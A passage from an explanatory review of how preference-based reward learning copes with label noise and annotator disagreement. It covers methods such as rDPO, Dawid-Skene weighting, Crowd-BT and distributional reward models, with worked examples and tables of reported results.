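Ray Chowdhury and colleagues didn't know the error rate in HH, so they tried four values of ε for rDPO and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on test comparisons. They measured how much each method raised the win rate over the model before preference training. With GPT-2, the improvement was 24.3% for rDPO, 22.2% for DPO and 18.3% for cDPO. With Llama-2 7B, it was 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%, in the same order. They give no margins of error, and choosing ε by rDPO's results gave that method a small advantage.

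The other comparison is the 0% column for HH in the table above, where the sigmoid loss leads DPO by 1.3 points. cDPO and rDPO can't be tested there, because both are identical to DPO when ε is zero. The sigmoid loss also leads by 3 points on unflipped UltraFeedback, but those labels came from GPT-4.

Even these gains may not come from correcting errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports that its method, trained on flipped labels, beat DPO trained on the original ones, with win rates of 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1 as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%. Flipping more labels adds no information, so something other than error correction must contribute, perhaps less overfitting. PLC-DPO, a rival method in the same paper, performed about as well overall, although the pairs it corrected were no more likely to be flipped than randomly chosen pairs.

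### From answers to control tasks

The corrected losses can train a robot's reward model without any change to the formula. The closest evidence that this helps is the PPO result on film reviews, where the policy also learned from a reward model trained on the labels. But that reward model gave one score to each finished text, while a robot's has to assign a reward to every step of a clip, which can be up to 200 steps long. Value learning then adds up the step rewards over a whole run.

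The order of the options is not enough for that purpose. Nishimori and colleagues note that symmetric losses preserve the order of rewards but can't recover their sizes. In the earlier gamble, a risky action earns 5 a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, so on average it is better than a safe action worth 0. A sigmoid loss tends to widen the gap between each risky outcome and the safe action as far as the network allows. If the two gaps end up equal, the risky action appears to lose on average, and the policy avoids it. With enough labels and the right flip rate, the unbiased loss would restore the values of 5 and −2, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels required, and a typical control dataset has only 2,000.

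Choosing the flip rate ε is also harder in control tasks. The share of labels that contradict the task reward is a poor estimate of it, because that share includes close calls and judgements by another standard. If a quarter of a crowd's labels contradict the task reward because workers prefer a normal gait, setting ε to 0.25 doesn't move the reward model towards the task reward. Most labels on those pairs still favour the normal gait, so rDPO would strengthen that preference.

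## What happens when annotators disagree with one another

Measuring a flip rate or a contradiction rate requires a stand-in for the truth, such as the task reward, and most human datasets don't have one. But if several people label the same pair, researchers can measure how often they agree. When two annotators choose opposite answers, no single ranking fits both labels. The disagreement doesn't show which label is wrong, or whether the annotators were judging by the same standard.

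Few control datasets have several labels per pair, so most of the measurements come from comparisons of chatbot answers.

### How often people agree

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared the two research reports in each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts gave the same label 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.43. It was higher for reports on law (0.50) and science and technology (0.48) than for those on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35).

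*SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, had three annotators assign each sample one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of samples, two of the three on 53%, and none on 8%. A pair of annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guesses. In *TaP* (2025), human agreement on 300 samples was close to 80%, above the 60% to 75% that the paper gives for comparison. Language models acting as annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

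Two different crowds can produce the same agreement rate of 71.4%. In the first, each annotator is right 82.7% of the time on every pair and errors are independent, so two annotators agree with probability 0.827² + 0.173² = 0.714. In the second, everybody agrees on 42.8% of pairs and opinion is evenly divided on the rest, which gives 0.428 + 0.572/2 = 0.714. Extra votes would settle nearly every pair in the first crowd but none of the divided pairs in the second.

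Distinguishing these crowds requires at least four labels per pair. With three, both crowds would be unanimous on 57% of pairs. With four, the votes would split two against two on 12% of pairs in the first crowd and 21% in the second.

The difference affects how to judge a trained model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on its labels, and its own model reached 65.7%. That ceiling is correct for the second crowd. In the first crowd, a model that was always right would match 83% of individual labels, so the trained model would have much more room to improve.

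### Why they disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, sorts the causes by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotators. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of annotator disagreement in two datasets of chatbot answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four labels each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five labels each. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone using it would have underestimated how often annotators disagree.

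The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded possible causes of the disagreement. One pair can have several causes. The table leaves out two causes that applied to 5% of pairs or fewer.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
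| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not from annotators' mistakes. The table only partly supports this. The last row counts mistakes in the chatbots' answers, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant. No row could count accidental clicks, because they can't be detected from the text. If two answers differ in length, a disagreement caused by inattention could also be attributed to that difference. To measure carelessness, the researchers would need to have the same annotators compare the same answers again and see how often their choices changed.

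Given why annotators disagree, discarding every disputed pair would probably remove some labels that aren't mistakes. In Metcalf and colleagues' walker experiment, training on the pairs with the most agreement made policies worse on two of the three tasks.

### Three votes on one pair, or one vote on each of three

Majority voting is the usual way to combine several labels. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

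$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If each vote has an error rate of 0.3, the majority of five votes is right 83.7% of the time. But the extra votes could have gone to other pairs. By the earlier calculation for random flips, a label with error rate ε on a close pair is worth (1 − 2ε)² clean labels. One vote is therefore worth 0.16 clean labels, and three votes on different pairs are worth 0.48. Three votes on the same pair are worth (1 − 0.432)² = 0.32, because their majority has an error rate of 0.216.

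| Accuracy of one annotator | Three votes on one pair | One vote on each of three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 1.92 |

Single votes are better in every row, and their advantage is largest when the annotators are accurate, because extra votes then rarely change the label. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) poses the same choice for a budget of 12,000 labels, which can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. If the labels were comparisons of close pairs by annotators with 70% accuracy, labeling 12,000 pairs once would be equivalent to 1,920 clean labels, and labeling 4,000 pairs three times would be equivalent to 1,290.

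Part of the loss comes from discarding the vote count. At 70% accuracy, a unanimous vote of three is right 93% of the time, but a two-to-one vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single annotator. Giving unanimous pairs more weight raises the value of three votes from 0.32 to 0.37, still below 0.48.

The calculation assumes that errors are random and independent, that useful pairs never run out, and that the reward model can pool labels from similar pairs. The second assumption is often reasonable, because a dataset of a million steps contains far more pairs than anyone could label. The third is weaker, because a flexible network may memorise the wrong label on a pair labelled only once, even when the labels on similar pairs contradict it.

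Repeated votes are still worth buying for some purposes. In a test set for checking reward models, the accuracy of the labels matters more than their number. Repeated votes can also help methods such as LiRE, which inserts each segment into a ranked list, because one wrong answer can produce several wrong pairs. They also show which pairs annotators disagree on and which workers often disagree with the rest. A researcher can buy them for only part of the data. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes collecting several labels for some examples and one or none for others.

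### Working out who is reliable

A majority vote counts every worker equally, so it can be less accurate than the best worker alone. If one worker is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time.

Nobody has to know the right answers to find that worker. Write qᵢ for worker i's accuracy and aᵢⱼ for how often workers i and j agree. If their errors are independent and each has the same accuracy whichever option is better, then

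$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2q_i - 1)(2q_j - 1)$$

In the example, the first worker agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree 52% of the time. The left-hand side is therefore 0.16 for each pair that includes the first worker and 0.04 for the remaining pair. Multiplying the two values of 0.16 and dividing by 0.04 gives (2q₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so q₁ is 0.9.

It could also be 0.1, because the square root can be negative. The agreement rates would be the same if all three workers reversed every answer. Such methods therefore have to assume that most workers, or the most influential ones, are right more often than wrong.

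The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, handles any number of workers by going back and forth between labels and accuracies:

1. Take the majority answer as a first estimate of each label.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy from how often that worker matches the estimated labels.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving each vote a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)).
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

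The full version uses the probability of each label instead of a firm choice. In step 3, a worker with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so one worker with 90% accuracy outvotes two with 60%. A worker who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so each of their answers counts as evidence for the opposite label.

These estimates need a lot of data. With 100 shared pairs, the standard error of an agreement rate near 50% is five percentage points, too large to tell 52% from 50%. If 100 workers split 2,000 labels evenly, each gives only 20. Even if the correct answers were known, an estimate from 20 labels would have a standard error of ten points for a worker who is 70% accurate.

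### A test on offline Atari recordings

Crowd-BT applies the same idea to a reward model. It uses the earlier random-flip formula but gives each annotator a separate error rate, and training estimates these rates and the rewards together.

Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, extended this to offline reinforcement learning. Their method, Deep Crowd-BT, estimates how reliable each label is from who gave it, what others answered on the same pair, and what the current reward model predicts. They tested it on recordings of four Atari games with 2,500 simulated annotators, whose average accuracy was 70%. Each annotator labelled at most 20 pairs, and each pair had at most ten labels.

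Deep Crowd-BT gave the best final policies on Seaquest and Enduro. On Breakout and BeamRider, majority voting learned more slowly but reached a final performance close to Deep Crowd-BT's. The ordinary model trained on all the labels matched Deep Crowd-BT only on BeamRider. Deep Crowd-BT's more elaborate reliability estimate did not always help, since plain Crowd-BT did slightly better on Breakout, although it did much worse on Seaquest. Zhang and Kashima ran each condition three times.

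The label errors left after voting may not explain why majority voting fell behind. Each simulated annotator chose between three answers, including a tie, and was equally likely to pick either wrong one when mistaken. With ten votes, the most common answer would be right about 97% of the time. If most pairs had close to ten labels, the advantage on Seaquest and Enduro probably came partly from some other feature of the method. All the methods used the same labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether ten votes on one pair were a good use of the budget.

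### Crowd-PrefRL

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) combines users' votes with the spectral meta-learner. This method records each choice as +1 or −1, computes the covariance between each pair of users' choices, and takes the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix. Each user's entry in the eigenvector is the weight of their vote, and it is roughly proportional to how far their accuracy exceeds chance. The combined label is the sign of the weighted sum of the votes.

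The researchers used B-Pref's teacher formula to simulate 100 crowds of each size: 7, 11 and 15 users. Most users had error rates between 15% and 40%. Weighted labels had fewer errors than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. They also had fewer errors than the best single user's labels in nearly all the crowds. The advantage was larger when users differed more in accuracy.

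Chhan and colleagues then trained policies online to make a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a cheetah move. They chose two crowds of 15. In the first, weighted labels were about four points more accurate than majority labels and produced better policies on all three tasks. Policies for the walker and the four-legged robot came close to those trained on oracle labels. In the second crowd, weighted and majority labels were about equally accurate, and the policies differed much less. The researchers ran each condition ten times but dropped the two best and two worst runs, so the published spread understates the real one.

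In these experiments, every user labelled every pair. If users are right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 15 users is right 95% of the time and is worth 0.81 clean labels. The same 15 votes, each on a different pair, would be worth 2.4 clean labels. Better weighting can't close that gap, since the combined label for a pair is never worth more than one clean label. The experiments show a good way to combine votes that researchers already have, but not that researchers should buy so many votes per pair.

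In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimated how reliable each trainer was and asked for feedback only where the policy was uncertain. In their preliminary results, learning was faster on most tasks.

### Judging workers without repeated votes

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tried to judge annotators who never label the same pair. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives annotator k a trust value αₖ and sets the probability of choosing the first segment at

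$$P_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R^0 - R^1)}}$$

An annotator with a trust of 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. One with a trust of 0 chooses at random, and one with a trust of −1 tends to choose the worse segment. The annotators share a reward model, so one annotator's labels affect the predictions for another's pairs.

The researchers trained policies online with four simulated annotators, one of whom reversed its preferences. On a robot-arm sweeping task, their method succeeded about 85% of the time and RIME about half as often, while PEBBLE hardly ever succeeded. On the cheetah task, their method's return was about 800, and none of the other methods exceeded 570. Their method's advantage was smaller when the fourth annotator guessed instead of reversing its preferences.

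They also tried a Dawid-Skene version of the reward model on a walker, with two reliable annotators, two who guessed and one whose labels were reversed. Its return levelled off at about 850 and later dropped to about 700, compared with 950 for the trust-based version.

An annotator who consistently reversed their labels was often more useful than one who guessed. In one comparison, two of five annotators were reliable and two guessed, with 500 labeled comparisons in total. The return was 533 when the fifth annotator reversed their labels and 263 when the fifth also guessed. This difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. But when reversed annotators outnumber reliable ones, the method learns the wrong direction. In a simulation without a policy, it recovered the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one reversed, and in none of the runs with one reliable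 and three reversed.

Few real workers are likely to choose the worse segment on purpose. A worker who ranks gait above distance agrees with the task reward on many pairs but disagrees when the segment with the better gait covers less distance. A single trust value can't describe that worker, and lowering it would also discount the labels that everybody agrees with. Hosseini and colleagues leave situation-dependent trust to future work.

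### When nobody is wrong

All these methods assume that each pair has one correct answer. If annotators want different things, fitting one reward to their pooled labels resolves the disagreement by a rule nobody chose.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited labels and every pair of options compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks the options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. Here, an option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option.

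In a made-up example, 60% of annotators care most about speed and 40% about stability. They compare three ways of walking, and each annotator always picks the one they value more.

| Way of walking | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Wins against the others | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast hop | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% | 0.27 |
| Brisk walk | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 0 |
| Slow walk | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% | −0.27 |

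The brisk walk has the highest average value and is nearly ideal for everyone, but the fitted reward is highest for the fast hop. The labels record that the larger group prefers hopping but omit how small that preference is. If the larger group valued the brisk walk at 1 instead of 9, every label would stay the same, but the walk's average value would fall to 4.2 and the fast hop would have the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons alone.

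The ranking also depends on what else is in the dataset. For example, the dataset might also include a brisk walk with a slight limp, which both groups value at 8.

| Way of walking | Average value | Wins against the others | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk walk | 9 | 67% | 0.54 |
| Fast hop | 6 | 60% | 0.32 |
| Slow walk | 4 | 40% | −0.32 |
| Brisk walk with a limp | 8 | 33% | −0.54 |

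The brisk walk now ranks first because it beats the limping version in every comparison, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three options. The limping version ranks last despite having the second-highest average value. In offline training, the recordings determine which options people compare, so two datasets labelled by the same crowd can lead to different rewards.

People could also exploit the rule. If the larger group falsely claimed to prefer the limp to the ordinary brisk walk, the fast hop would return to first place.

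Pooling labels does less harm if annotators differ only by random noise with the same distribution for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fitted reward then ranks options in the same order as their average value across annotators. Pooling becomes a problem when annotators disagree more about some options than others.

A single reward score also hides disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's one-to-five scores, using labels already combined across annotators. The average gap between the model's scores for the two responses in a pair was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. Evaluation can hide disagreement too. A language model used as a judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where annotators'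 preferences diverged, about as often as in pairs where they agreed.

### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative gives each option a distribution of rewards. In one version, the network predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and the probability that option a beats option b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

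where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version predicts the probability of each of several fixed reward levels.

They tested both on Anthropic's HH data, where some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models received no information about which instruction applied to each label. The first version attributed 89% of the variation in reward to the answers when trained only on the helpfulness labels, and 77% when trained only on the harmlessness labels. On the combined data, the figure fell to 53%, which indicated that the model lacked information that affected the labels.

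The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing harm. For the "cautious" scores, they used the bottom 1% of each answer's predicted distribution.

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
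| Ordinary | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a distribution chose the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model until the researchers used the cautious score. That score favours options that nobody strongly dislikes. In the walking example, it would favour the brisk walk over the fast hop. But it can also let a small group veto something that most people value highly. Careless labelling can also widen the predicted distribution, so a wide distribution doesn't prove that people hold different values.

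Zhang and colleagues tested similar models on ordinary disagreement. They measured how often each model matched an annotator's choice, and how well it separated diverging pairs from those annotators agreed on. On the second measure, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, finding disagreement | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, finding disagreement |
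|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Average and spread, earlier version | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Average and spread, their version | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The earlier version, which follows Siththaranjan and colleagues, was slightly better at detecting disagreement, but its accuracy fell by over ten points. Zhang and colleagues avoided that loss by also using ties and the strength of each preference, and by accounting for similar answers receiving similar scores. Their training data therefore needed several detailed labels per pair, and even the best model detected disagreement only moderately well. Neither group trained a policy on these rewards.

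### Separate rewards for separate groups

A distribution shows that people differ, but not which people hold which preference. Chhan and colleagues used the weights from their voting method to find groups with shared preferences. They simulated a hopper with 11 users who wanted it to run forward and 4 who wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups when the recordings came from early in training, but not when they came from a better-trained hopper, because running and jumping had improved together and both groups preferred the same clips.

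In a crowd of 150 users, 40 wanted high jumps, and an automatic clustering method found both groups in the early recordings. Combining votes within each group then gave labels with an error rate of about 1% for the minority and no errors for the majority. The researchers did not train a policy for each group.

This takes many labels. If all 150 users label 100 pairs each, they give 15,000 labels, over seven times the usual 2,000 for a control dataset. Chhan and colleagues say an alternative method, which infers a distribution of rewards across users, needs 7,500 comparisons per user. Splitting an existing dataset takes less labeling but leaves fewer labels for each group. If a quarter of the workers form a minority, their reward model is trained on about 500 of 2,000 labels. Quality control can remove the minority altogether, since an expert-based filter like Uni-RLHF's can't distinguish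 a consistent minority from careless workers.

Datasets designed to capture disagreement between annotators are starting to appear for language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces one with 2,582 prompts, each annotated by at least ten people. The researchers deliberately generated varied answers to each prompt, because a model's usual answers are too alike to reveal what people disagree about. Offline control has the same problem when the recorded behaviour is too alike. For example, if every recorded walker hops, collecting more labels won't show which annotators would have preferred a normal gait.
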